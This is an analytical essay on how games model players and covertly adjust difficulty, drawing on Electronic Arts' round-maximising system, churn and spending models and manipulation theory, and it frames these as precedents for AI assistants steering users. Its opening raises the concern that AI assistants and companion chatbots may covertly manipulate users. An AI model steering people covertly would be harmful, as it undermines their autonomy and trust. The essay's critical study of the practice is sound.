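# Player modeling and dynamic difficulty in games as precedents for covert AI steering

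## How games adapt to players, and when adaptation becomes covert steering

Many video games automatically adjust their difficulty in response to data about the player, which designers call dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA). A shooting game may send fewer enemies once a player has died several times, and a racing game may slow the leading computer-driven cars so that a player who has fallen behind can catch up. DDA relies on a player model, a statistical description that a company builds from recorded play to predict players' skill, mood, spending and how likely they are to quit. The company can also use the model to choose a player's opponents, set the odds of a prize or time an offer in the game's shop.

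Players often do not know that any of this happens. Game companies have long experience with software that measures its users and quietly adjusts what they get, sometimes for the company's benefit. People now worry about AI assistants and companion chatbots doing the same.

### The adaptation loop

*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) explains how a developer builds a dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) system. The developer picks a few variables that reflect success and failure (three to five are usually enough). The system records them during play, compares them with a reference value, and alters the game when they diverge from it. When it runs continuously, the system repeatedly records play, estimates the player's state, chooses a change, observes the response, and updates the estimate.

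Take an invented puzzle game in which the player swaps coloured tiles to clear a board within 25 moves. The developer has tried it out on volunteers and found that those who enjoyed themselves cleared ten levels an hour. A new player, Ana, clears six. One of the measures that Sepulveda and colleagues offer is a plain ratio:

performance = current performance ÷ expected performance at that point

Ana's ratio of levels cleared to levels expected is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. In the worked example, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 is acceptable; the game is too hard if the ratio is lower and too easy if it is higher. So the software gives Ana two extra moves per level. In her second hour she clears nine levels against an expected ten, which raises her ratio to 0.9, and the software keeps the setting. It also stores the result, because two extra moves are now a better first guess for the next player with a record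 like Ana's.

A lever is anything the software can change. In this game, the levers are the number of moves, the mix of tiles, the obstacles on the board and the offers in the shop. The objective is the quantity that the developer wants the software to raise or lower, and for Ana it was a ratio close to 1. Suppose the objective were sales instead. The company sells five extra moves for a dollar, and it knows from its records that players like Ana buy most often when they fail with only a tile or two left. Software tuned for sales would record the same play and use the same levers, but it would keep Ana just short of winning. She would see a hard level either way and couldn't tell from the board which objective the software was tuned for.

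### From cartridges to live services

Games have adapted to their players for almost as long as video games have been sold commercially. Midway's arcade shooter *Gun Fight* (1975) gave a player who had just been shot an extra object, such as a cactus, to hide behind. In *Art of Computer Game Design*, the game designer Chris Crawford (1982) argued that a game should carry its player smoothly from beginner to expert. "Ideally, the progression is automatic", he wrote, with the game adding advanced features as the computer detects proficient play, though in most games of the time players had to declare their own level.

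Under his next heading, "The illusion of winnability", Crawford argued that a game must look winnable to everyone but never be winnable, or it loses its appeal. He thought *Pac-Man* came closest to this ideal. Players persist when they blame a failure on their own correctable mistake. Crawford was giving advice about clean design, which involved no hidden adjustment. But if the software arranged Ana's near miss, she keeps playing because she falsely believes that she failed through her own mistake.

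A game cartridge sold in 1982 contained all the game's rules, and its maker couldn't see how anyone played after the sale. Even *Resident Evil 4* (2005), which graded players on a ten-point scale and adjusted the enemies to match, did this on the player's own machine. Most players never knew about the adjustment, which was mentioned only in the official strategy guide. With internet connections, a company that runs its game as a continuously updated service, which the industry calls live operations, receives a record of every session and can change the rules on any day, for everyone or for one player.

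Playtika, an Israeli company founded in 2010 whose games include *Bingo Blitz*, describes the practice to investors in its *2025 Annual Report*. The company analyses how individuals play, designs experiences to suit them, and delivers content and offers "at the right times", which it says turns users into payers and keeps them paying. The loop's objective here is revenue. The passage does not specify what the company adjusts, so it should not be read as evidence of hidden changes in difficulty.

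### What free-to-play companies count

*Level Up or Game Over* (2024), a study of deceptive design in mobile games, recounts that publishers once earned their money mainly from up-front retail sales. Free-to-play (or "freemium") games cost nothing to download and earn their income from in-app purchases of virtual goods, virtual currency, extra content, and sometimes an advantage over other players. Unlike a retail buyer, who has paid before playing, a player of these games may get bored after a week and never pay.

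Most players pay nothing on any given day. Playtika (2026) reported an average of 8.0 million daily users for the second quarter of 2026, of whom 4.6% bought something on a typical day. By the third quarter, the company had 7.1 million daily users and 333,000 daily payers, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Playtika calls off sale search as Q3 revenue holds flat at $674m* (2026). Daily revenue came to $1.03 per user, or roughly $22 per payer if divided among payers alone. The user and payer counts are slightly high because someone who plays two Playtika games in a day counts twice. Playtika lists its dependence on a small share of users as a business risk.

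Churn means that a player has stopped playing for a set period, from hours to weeks depending on the study. Retention is the share of players who are still playing after a set time, such as seven days from installation. Engagement is the measured amount of use, in rounds, days or hours. Low churn, high retention and high engagement are often signs of a good game. But *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research, notes that retention is observed behaviour and not a direct measure of enjoyment. People also return to games they have come to resent, to protect a streak or because their friends are there. DDA can be used to make a game more enjoyable or to keep people playing. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend it both because it keeps players properly challenged and because of its potential effect on retention and monetization.

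To learn whether a change works, a company needs a control group of randomly chosen users who do not get the change. Suppose the puzzle company wants to test whether extra moves bring back players who fail a level five times. These players are more likely to leave than others, with or without help. If the company gave all of them extra moves, and 50% returned the next day against 70% of other players, the moves would look harmful even if they had helped. So the company gives the moves to a random half of them and uses the other half as the control group. If 50% of the helped players return and 44% of the control group do, the moves raised next-day return by six percentage points. Comparing this week with last week would not isolate the effect of the moves, because a holiday or a new batch of levels could also have changed how many players returned.

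Such a test measures only what the company counted. It shows that six more players in a hundred came back, but not whether they had a better time. The company also now has a measurement, which its players lack, of how much their behaviour shifted in response to a change they may never have noticed.

### Two questions about what the player knows

Covert steering means changing what a person experiences to influence their behaviour, while hiding the change, its purpose or both. For games, the two separate questions are whether the player knows that the game adapts and whether they know what the adaptation is for.

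| Knows that the game adapts? | Knows what it is for? | Example | Covert steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A chess app offers an opponent that weakens when the player falls behind, and the menu explains that this keeps games close. | No |
| Yes | No | The puzzle game advertises "levels that adjust to you". The company does not mention that it tunes them to sell extra moves. | Yes |
| No | Yes | The makers of an adventure game say they want everyone to reach the ending. They do not say that enemies disappear after repeated deaths. | Yes |
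| No | No | A player takes the tiles for random. The software deals poor ones just before it offers extra moves for sale. | Yes |

The adventure game counts as covert steering even though many players would thank its makers, because the term describes what a company does and leaves open whether it is wrong. Developers are commonly advised to hide this kind of help. Sepulveda and colleagues tell them to make changes where players will not notice, such as while the character is dead or between scenes, because they say awareness of a change affects the experience.

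The advertised puzzle game is the easiest of the four to misjudge because its notice is true but incomplete. A player who reads that the levels respond to her will naturally assume that they respond for her benefit, so the notice may leave her more trusting than if she had been told nothing.

A hidden change is steering only if someone intends it to affect behaviour, so lowering picture quality on a slow phone does not count. Because knowledge comes in degrees, the test of whether steering is covert should be what an ordinary player understands while playing. Playtika discloses its aims in an annual report that anyone can download, but hardly any bingo player will.

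### Is hidden influence manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They accept that it can cost people money, but they consider the loss of autonomy the deeper harm. Someone who knows that another person is trying to influence her can take that into account and discount for it. If Ana knew that the company had tuned the level to sell moves, she could weigh that aim when deciding whether to pay, but she can't do so if she believes she was unlucky.

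In *(Online) Manipulation*, the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his cases, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York and openly guilt-trips her. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she eventually cancels. In another case, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why the ads reached her, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

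Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply to such cases that either the daughter could not resist the pressure, in which case her father coerced her, or she could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. On their view, neither is manipulation. I doubt this will satisfy many readers in Zaire's case, but the reply is consistent, and intuitions about examples will not settle the matter.

Klenk also argues that manipulation need not be hidden. If it had to be, it would stop being manipulation as soon as its target saw through it. Whether a salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert his customer is, when it should depend on what the salesman does. Worse, a customer who could have spotted the trick would seem partly at fault for missing it, and policy would shift towards educating the public and away from restraining companies.

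Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. He first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, while the typical manipulator plans with great care.

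The two accounts disagree about disclosure. Suppose the puzzle company adds a clear notice that levels get harder when a player seems likely to buy. On the hidden-influence view, a player who has understood the notice is no longer being manipulated, whatever she buys. On Klenk's view, the company may still be manipulating her, since it chooses whatever sells and does not care whether the method shows her a reason to buy. The drawback of his account is that it also covers parents who coax small children, and probably the kindly adventure game. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

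Covert steering does not exactly match either account. It doesn't require exploiting a weakness, and it excludes pressure that a company applies openly. The concept is useful because an outsider may be able to check whether a case qualifies by finding out what the company changed, why, and what it told its players.

### Why games are informative precedents

Games suit that kind of checking unusually well. They have few adjustable settings. An investigator could list all of a tile puzzle's on one sheet of paper, whereas a chatbot can vary every word of every reply. Outcomes are easy to count because a game's servers log rounds, days and purchases, so investigators can measure the size of an effect as well as its direction. Some of the systems are also publicly documented. Company researchers have published experiments on difficulty with large numbers of players, and litigation has exposed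 other practices, as when the games company Skillz sued its rival Papaya over software opponents presented as people.

The record is lopsided, though. Companies choose which experiments to publish, and a court examines only the systems that somebody already suspected.

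## How a game builds a model of its player

Ana's puzzle game modelled her with one ratio, the number of levels she cleared divided by the number expected. Commercial games record far more. Whenever a player starts a level, fails, buys something or messages a friend, the game can send a time-stamped entry to the company's servers. The industry calls these entries telemetry. Analysts condense them into features, which are numbers that summarise a player over some period.

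| What the game logs | Features an analyst might compute | What they help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Results of levels and matches | Share won, current losing streak | Skill, quitting |
| Start and end times | Sessions per week, days since the last session, usual hour of play | Quitting |
| Failures and restarts | Attempts per level | How hard this player finds a level |
| Purchases | Days until the first purchase, total spent, purchases straight after a loss | Future spending |
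| Friends, teams and chat | Messages sent, share of matches played with friends | Quitting |

Turning the log into features takes a lot of cleaning. For *Predicting Player Churn with LLMs*, Schneider, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) collected 163 days of records from two servers of DDRaceNetwork, a free cooperative platform game. The game has no accounts, so they matched players by name and by a code that each copy of the game sends when it connects. That reduced 17,727 names to 14,969 apparent individuals. They discarded unusable sessions and joined sessions less than 15 seconds apart, leaving 70,507 periods of play. From these they computed 14 features for each player over seven days, including the longest gap between sessions, the number of chat messages, and how often the player asked to be put back on the last platform.

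### Estimating skill

The best-known skill estimate is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It first turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score for the player, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

If draws are impossible, the expected score is simply the probability of winning. After the match, the system moves the rating towards the result:

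new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose Ana, rated 1500, plays Ben, rated 1700, and K is 32. The gap is 200 points, so her expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If she wins, she gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and Ben loses the same number. If she loses, which is the more likely result, she drops only about 8.

Elo treats a rating of 1500 the same whether it is based on five matches or five thousand. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the games company Electronic Arts, explains that Glicko adds a second number for how uncertain the rating is. The uncertainty shrinks as someone plays and grows during a long absence, so a surprising result moves a newcomer's rating further than a regular player's. Microsoft researchers developed TrueSkill, which extends the approach to teams and to matches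 with any number of players.

Puzzle players have no opponent, so companies often count attempts instead. In *Difficulty Modelling in Mobile Puzzle Games*, Kristensen and Burelli (2024) studied the first 500 levels of *Lily's Garden*, a free-to-play game with close to a million daily users. After the introductory levels, players needed about 3.2 attempts per level on average, but some needed 30 or more on hard levels. Because the average is a poor guide to any one player, Kristensen and Burelli also tried to predict how many attempts each person would need.

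### Predicting who will leave

Churn prediction is a classification problem in which software predicts whether each player will leave or return. An analyst picks a past date, computes each player's features from the days before it, and labels players "churned" if they did not come back within a chosen window after it. A model trained on these examples can then estimate the risk that a current player will leave.

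Logistic regression is the simplest common method. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total z into a probability between 0 and 1:

churn risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented model for the puzzle game, z = −0.4 + 0.3 × (days since the last session) − 0.2 × (sessions in the past week). Ana last played four days ago and had two sessions in the past week, so z is 0.4 and her risk is 60%. If she had played yesterday and had five sessions in the past week, z would be −1.1 and her risk would be 25%. The company trains the model by finding the weights that best fit past players, whose outcomes it already knows.

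A model can rank players correctly by their risk of leaving and still get the probabilities wrong. It is calibrated if, among all the players to whom it assigns a 60% risk, about 60 in 100 leave. This matters when a company weighs the cost of a gift against the chance of losing a player. Chen and colleagues at Electronic Arts used data from 36.9 million one-against-one matches played by 1.68 million people. Their logistic regression used the results, goal differences and timing of each player's last ten matches, the outcome of the upcoming match, and counts of recent play. The predicted rates of leaving were close to the actual rates, especially for risks below 80%.

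More elaborate methods improve only modestly on logistic regression. Schneider and colleagues compared methods on the DDRaceNetwork data using weighted F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Logistic regression scored 0.776, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.791.

The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2025. With a description of the features and only 14 labelled examples, it scored 0.787 on a sample of 1,000 cases, the same as an XGBoost model trained on the full training data. With no examples, it scored 0.731. When the researchers also hid what the task was and replaced the feature names with letters, its score fell to 0.119. GPT-4.1 had evidently learned something useful about why people stop playing before it saw any data from this game.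 A small studio with few records could therefore buy a fairly good churn model ready-made.

### How the window changes the objective

To measure churn, researchers have to decide how long an absence counts as leaving. In the DDRaceNetwork data, 80.1% of cases would be labeled churn with a one-day window and 71.2% with a seven-day window. The researchers chose seven days, partly because 86.6% of the players who came back did so within a week.

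The Electronic Arts model counted players as having churned if they did not play again within eight hours. In simulations using that definition, nearly half of the players churned after each match, though most of them had presumably stopped to sleep or go to work. Measured over seven days, the churn risk in one of the company's games was between 2.6% and 5.1%, depending on the player's recent results.

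A player who plays for forty minutes every evening never churns if churn is defined as seven days without playing, but churns every night if it is defined as eight hours. Changing this player's habits would not improve the results of software built to reduce seven-day churn. Software built to reduce eight-hour churn gets better results whenever the player plays one more match at midnight or gets up early to play before work. A company using either system could truthfully tell investors that it was reducing churn.

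The DDRaceNetwork study counted players as having returned even if they joined for only a few seconds. A system trained on that label could succeed by getting people to log in briefly, for instance to collect a daily reward, whether or not they wanted to play.

### Predicting who will pay

Companies are especially interested in churn among high spenders. Julian Runge and three co-authors built a churn model for high-value players of a casual social game in 2014 and, according to Chen and colleagues at Electronic Arts, showed how the game could use the model to make promotions more effective. Later models forecast revenue directly by estimating a player's lifetime value, which is the revenue the player will bring in over a set period.

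AviaGames, a maker of mobile games, uses data from a player's first seven days to forecast revenue from that player over 60 days. *SHORE* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's new model, trained and tested on about 4.6 million samples from three games. Its inputs include the player's age, gender, region, daily playing time and winnings. In a live test, the model cut the average error rate from 0.108 to 0.056.

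The model predicted individual players' spending less well than that figure suggests. The correlation between players' predicted and actual rank in spending was only about 0.21 to 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The model did better on the normalised Gini coefficient, which rewards ranking the biggest spenders near the top, scoring 0.59 to 0.72 out of 1. The Gini result matters more to a company deciding how much to pay for advertising.

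Forecasts of player spending can increase sales. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Game Lifetime Value Prediction in WeChat*, built a forecasting model for the small games inside Tencent's messaging app, using 3.73 million samples. They report that as few as 0.1% of registered users may buy anything. Given one buyer and one non-buyer, the model gave the buyer the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (a measure called AUC). When Tencent used the forecasts to place advertisements, the value of sales was 8.4% higher than in a control group. The experiment changed which games people saw advertised but did not change the games themselves.

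A company can also model players without owning a game. The phone maker OPPO sees which games its customers install, open and delete, and what they search for in its app store. A single game's developer would see only a small part of this history. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *User Representation via Cross Multi-source Behavior Pre-training for Mobile Games*, trained a model on 180 days of these records from 1.95 million users, who, according to the paper, had authorised this. The model predicted who would take up or return to six games, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.99.

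### Modelling what players feel

None of these models measures whether players are having fun. To predict that, researchers need a separate record of the experience, which they can get by asking players. Noor Shaker, Georgios Yannakakis and Julian Togelius trained models on questionnaires about a platform game, then used the models to search for levels that players should find fun. In a similar proposal for matchmaking, inspired by the shooter *Ghost Recon Online*, a neural network would learn from the ratings players give after each match.

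Yannakakis and his co-authors have also had people rate recordings of play moment by moment. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes one of their collections, in which 124 participants rated how aroused they felt throughout more than 1,100 videos from nine games. In another study, 20 people played *The Division 2*, a commercial shooter, for about an hour each. The researchers used the footage and controller inputs to classify ten-second stretches as high or low engagement. Their classifications were correct 72% of the time on average, excluding stretches close to each player's average engagement, which are the hardest to classify.

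Bodily signals are hard to interpret, though they might seem more objective than ratings. In a study of 13 people playing a clone of *Angry Birds*, a model trained on the loudness of video creators' voices identified the level that the players found most intense. But its moment-to-moment estimates mostly correlated negatively with the electrical activity of the players' skin, and the researchers could not establish which signal was right. Another team tested whether three general-purpose AI models that process images and text could judge engagement in nine shooter games, without giving them examples. The models often did no better than always giving the most common answer.

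Language models can also infer a player's personality from a play log, much as AI assistants build profiles from conversations. *Beyond Asking* (2026) notes that such a profile is hard to check because nobody can observe a player's underlying tendencies directly. It therefore creates artificial players with four known traits and tests whether the language model recovers them. Success shows that the method works on simulated players, whose behaviour follows rules the researchers wrote, but real people may not behave so consistently.

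### Where player models go wrong

Companies have almost no data on new players, so a common remedy is to start from a general assumption and correct it quickly. *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling* (González-Duque, Palm and Risi, 2021) describes a system that did this with Sudoku. Its initial estimates were three seconds for a nearly complete grid and ten minutes for the sparsest one. After each puzzle, it updated its estimate for that player and chose the next grid, aiming for a solving time of three minutes. It reliably found a suitable grid in fewer than five puzzles. Companies also lack data on new levels, for which Kristensen and Burelli got their most accurate predictions by combining group statistics with the results of software agents that had played the levels.

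Shared accounts cause a different error. If Ana's brother plays on her phone, the game models a person who doesn't exist, with her spending and his skill. Companies may soon be able to tell such players apart. In *PlayerEmbed*, Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the key presses and mouse movements of 1,000 DDRaceNetwork players. The network converts 20 seconds of input into a list of 128 numbers. The system then matches new play to the player whose earlier lists are most similar. From two minutes of play, it correctly identified those players about 95% of the time, and 1,000 others who were not in the training data 88% of the time. The same technique could detect an account thief, or recognise someone who has opened a new account to escape their old record.

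A company's own interventions also distort its data. Suppose the puzzle game gives extra moves to everyone who fails a level five times, and most of them return. A model trained on those records will rate repeated failure as fairly harmless, although the players may have come back only because of the help. If the company then withdraws the help because of the model's predictions, those players may leave. Tencent's researchers found that launches and limited-time events changed behaviour so much that existing models became unreliable, and they recommend retraining more often at such times. More frequent retraining would not fix the puzzle game's records, because the company would still need a control group of players who fail repeatedly and get no extra moves.

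Heavy use is not a reliable sign of loyalty, let alone enjoyment. One newcomer in the DDRaceNetwork data played for almost six hours over five sessions and sent 581 chat messages. Both XGBoost and GPT-4.1 predicted that the player would return, but they did not come back in the following week. A player who resents a game but keeps returning is harder to spot, because the churn model's prediction is correct and the company's figures look normal.

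### What a model can reveal about a vulnerable player

Telemetry can reveal a lot about a person's life. Suppose Ana starts playing at three in the morning, her sessions double in length, and she buys extra moves within a minute of each defeat. A friend who knew this would worry. A revenue model doesn't measure distress, but it will raise her predicted value if past players with that pattern spent heavily. The company might then send her more offers even though nobody there decided to target a person in trouble.

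*CognitionNet* (2025) studies a platform where people play games of skill for cash. The operator wanted to know why many of its most engaged and skilled regulars did not keep playing as intensely from month to month, and how to improve their experience. Players the paper calls "burnouts" kept playing but visited less often and substantially reduced their stakes. In an early model, the most influential variables were the time since the last game, the entry fee and the player's net gain, but its accuracy was barely above 60%. Some of these players may have made a sensible decision to lower their stakes, but a model that treats the change as a problem to prevent cannot distinguish them from players who were simply bored.

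This is evidence that companies predict behaviour closely tied to gambling harm, but not that they exploit it. The AviaGames and Tencent papers describe neither an attempt to single out people in distress nor a safeguard that would distinguish a wealthy enthusiast from someone spending their rent money. Companies have little reason to publish that they target people in distress, if they do, so internal documents and records of who received which offers would be much better evidence than research papers.

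## Changing the difficulty: from helping players to keeping them

A churn forecast is useful to a company only once its software acts on it, and in a single-player game the most obvious thing to change is the difficulty. Designers first adjusted difficulty to make games more enjoyable, and companies later did so to keep players from leaving. The two aims differ in when the software helps a player and in what its makers measure afterwards.

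### Flow and the argument for adjusting difficulty

The usual argument for adjusting difficulty comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who in the 1970s introduced the concept of flow, a state of complete and enjoyable concentration on a task. *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* (Robb and Zhang, 2022) lists among its features clear goals, a feeling of control, and a challenging activity that takes skill.

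A task far beyond a player's skill makes them anxious, and a task far below it bores them. *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) points out that either state may lead them to give up. Skill grows with practice, so a game has to get harder to keep a player in flow. But people learn at different speeds, so a fixed sequence of levels will suit some players and lose others. DDA is meant to give each player their own difficulty curve.

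Flow theory gives designers a reason to help players and companies a reason to expect those players to stay. But people also keep playing games they no longer enjoy.

### Hamlet, a system that predicts failure

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, by Hunicke and Chapman, describes Hamlet, an early research system built on the engine of Valve's shooter *Half-Life*. They wanted Hamlet to detect when a player was "flailing", which usually meant that she kept running out of something she needed, such as health or ammunition. They borrowed their method from inventory theory, which shops use to estimate when stock will run out.

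Hamlet records how much damage the player takes at each moment and computes the mean m and the standard deviation s. Over the next t moments, total damage should then roughly follow a bell curve with mean t × m and standard deviation √t × s. The risk of death is the part of that curve that lies above the player's remaining health:

risk = 1 − F(remaining health)

F is the probability that total damage stays at or below a given amount. Suppose a player has 45 points of health and has been losing 4 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over the next nine seconds, her expected loss is 36 points, with a standard deviation of 18. Her health is half a standard deviation above that expected loss, so her risk of dying is about 31%. If the game leaves her a health pack worth 27 points, the risk falls to about 2%.

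The calculation assumes that each hit is independent of the last, which is doubtful when four enemies have cornered the player. Hunicke and Chapman treated it as a crude warning and put more thought into what the game should do next. The game could weaken the enemies already attacking, which works at once, but a soldier who suddenly starts missing looks odd. It could instead change things the player has not yet met, such as the amount of ammunition carried by enemies in the next room. The player is less likely to notice this, but it is also less certain to help. Hamlet would take into account how often the player had died and how often it had already intervened.

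Hunicke and Chapman designed two policies for the finished version of Hamlet. The "comfort zone" would keep players at around half health. The "discomfort zone", for experienced players, would keep them at 15 or 20% health most of the time. The stated goal was to keep people in engaging stretches of play "for the most appropriate period of time". They planned to fit players with heart-rate monitors and count Hamlet a success if players stayed equally excited but lived longer. The paper reports no results from players.

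Commercial games have used similar methods, some more openly than others. Most players of *Resident Evil 4* never knew that the game was rating their performance. Valve's cooperative zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead* (2008) has an "AI Director" that constantly monitors the health, ammunition and positions of all four players, according to HP's *adaptive ai in games explained*. HP calls it arguably the most famous adaptive system in gaming, so many players presumably know that the game responds to them.

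### Do players enjoy adjusted games more?

The evidence that players enjoy adjusted games more is weaker than the popularity of flow theory would suggest. Robb and Zhang assigned 221 people to play a simple two-dimensional game that either adapted to their performance, stayed at the same difficulty, or got harder regardless of how they did. People who played the adaptive version performed significantly better, but the three groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or flow.

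Robb and Zhang describe earlier results on players' experience as mixed, and the studies they summarise suggest some reasons. In an experiment with 90 players, those who described themselves as casual gamers (only 19) preferred adaptive difficulty, while experienced gamers preferred a game that simply got harder. In a memory game, people performed better when the software set the difficulty but had more fun when they set it themselves. A Spanish-language learning game taught students more when it adapted to them, but didn't make them more motivated. Adaptation did raise players' self-reported engagement in a form of table tennis where projectors could shrink one side of the table to handicap the stronger player.

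Better performance is hard to interpret in such studies because some of the improvement comes automatically when software makes a game easier for people who fail. Hidden help may also give players false confidence. If Ana doesn't know about her two extra moves per level, she will reasonably conclude that she has improved, and she may be disappointed when the help stops.

Mi and Gao report a more favourable result from seven games they built in different genres. They had 100 people play each game without adjustment, with a simple form of adjustment, and with their full system, which makes the game easier or harder when a player's playing time starts to fall. Playing time and scores on an engagement questionnaire were highest with the full system. However, the reported test statistic is exactly the value produced when the three versions rank in the same order in all seven games. Mi and Gao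 therefore apparently compared seven averages rather than 100 individuals, which makes the analysis weaker than the number of participants suggests. They also advise designers not to change a player's own visible attributes, because that would reveal the adjustment.

Guo, Thawonmas and Ren also found mixed results when they reviewed the research in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, and they criticise the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory". On this evidence, a company cannot assume that adaptive difficulty makes its players enjoy a game more, and would have to ask them.

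### Electronic Arts maximises rounds played

Electronic Arts, whose churn model for matchmaking predicted absences of eight hours, also built a difficulty system for its mobile games. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, objected that systems like Hamlet only fix the immediate problem. Such a system can detect that a frustrated player needs an easier level, but it can't determine how much easier the level should be for the best long-term effect. To calculate that, the company chose to maximize the total number of rounds a person plays before leaving or finishing the game.

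Xue and colleagues describe a player's position by two numbers, the level k and the attempt t. Someone on her third try at level 12 is at (12, 3). After each round she moves up to the first attempt at the next level, retries the same level, or leaves for good. If w is her chance of winning, a the chance that she leaves after a win, and b the chance that she leaves after a loss, then:

chance of moving up = w × (1 − a)

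chance of retrying = (1 − w) × (1 − b)

chance of leaving = w × a + (1 − w) × b

For example, if w = 40%, a = 5% and b = 20%, she has a 38% chance of moving up, a 48% chance of retrying and a 14% chance of leaving.

Let R(k, t) be the number of rounds she can expect to play from position (k, t) onwards. It equals the current round plus the expected rounds from wherever she goes next:

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a) × R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b) × R(k, t+1)

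(The published equation has R(k+1, t) in place of R(k+1, 1), but according to the text, winners move to the first attempt at the next level.) The company estimated a and b from past players, counting anyone who stayed away for seven days as having left. It could then choose w to maximize R, within the limits of the available boards. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game, where R is zero because no rounds remain.

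To see what this objective leads to, suppose a game has two levels, and players have a 25% chance of winning on a hard board and a 75% chance on an easy one. Nobody leaves after a win, half the players leave after their first loss on a level, and the rest leave after their second loss on that level.

At level 2, the last level, a player on her second attempt will play exactly one more round, because she finishes the game if she wins and leaves if she loses. On her first attempt, the expected number of rounds is one plus the probability of a retry. This is 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.375 with a hard board and 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.125 with an easy board, so the software picks the hard board.

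On level 1, the software picks the easy board for both attempts. Winning leads to a level worth 1.375 rounds, so a second attempt is worth 1 + 0.75 × 1.375 = 2.03 rounds with an easy board and 1 + 0.25 × 1.375 = 1.34 with a hard one. A first attempt is worth 1 + 0.75 × 1.375 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 2.03 = 2.29 rounds with an easy board and 2.11 with a hard one.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Expected rounds | Players who finish the game |
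|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 2.07 | 71% |
| Easy | Hard | 2.29 | 29% |
| Hard | Easy | 1.76 | 29% |
| Hard | Hard | 1.85 | 12% |

The best policy for the company is to help players through level 1 and then obstruct them on level 2. Players then play 10% more rounds than they would if every board were easy, but the share who reach the end falls from 71% to 29%. A player who was glad of the help on level 1 would not know that the same calculation led the game to obstruct her an hour later.

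The real game had more than 200 levels, so its ending mattered much less than in this example, but the software makes the same comparison at every level. Because R changes linearly with w, the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest board available. It is the easiest if moving up is expected to lead to more future rounds than trying again, after allowing for the risk of leaving in each case, and the hardest otherwise. The formula counts rounds and does not include enjoyment. Xue and colleagues see counting rounds as an advantage because it stops the system from rushing players to the end.

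### How the system worked in a live game

The company tested the system in a match-three game, in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three or more of the same colour. The game generated each starting board from one of 100 seeds, numbers that fix an otherwise random arrangement. On one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest. Before every round, the game requested a difficulty from the company's server, which picked at random among the five most suitable seeds so that players would not keep getting the same board.

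Xue and colleagues required a way to adjust difficulty that players could not see. Lowering the target score would also have made a level easier, but players would notice the change when they retried, and the researchers argue that this would spoil the sense of accomplishment even for those who then won. Players would not notice a chosen seed, because every board looks random.

The system used average rates of leaving for each level and attempt, so two people on their third try at level 12 got boards of the same difficulty, whatever their skill or history. Xue and colleagues considered using individual churn forecasts but left them out because these would have complicated the calculation. They also used the results in a way that needed no secrecy. When the system kept recommending easier boards for a level, designers knew that the level was too hard for most people and could fix it for everyone.

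The experiment began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. A control group received random seeds, as in the ordinary game, while the share of players on the new system grew from 10% to 40% and then 70% over about six months. Players on the new system played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds a day, adjusted for group size. The often quoted gain of up to 9% is in minutes played on Android phones in the second phase, when the daily total rose from about 3.79 million to 4.13 million minutes.

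Revenue did not change significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly retained people who were close to leaving, and that such people are unlikely to spend. The company still benefited, because players who stay can buy later or watch advertisements. Xue and colleagues did not ask players whether they were enjoying the game more.

### What the company patented

A patent Electronic Arts applied for in March 2016 covers a more personal version. It starts from the premise that developers want their software "to engage users for as long as possible". Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic difficulty adjustment*, add that the longer someone plays a game, the more likely it is that they enjoy it. This assumption lets the company treat playing time as a proxy for enjoyment.

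In the patented method, software uses a player's records to predict how likely she is to stop playing, then selects a seed based on that prediction. The company grades the seeds' difficulty by watching people play them, so a seed on which 80% of users fail counts as harder than one on which 20% fail. In one example, the software gives an easy game to a user with a "high" risk of leaving. It may also estimate why she is likely to leave, and if the game is too easy for her, it can choose a harder seed.

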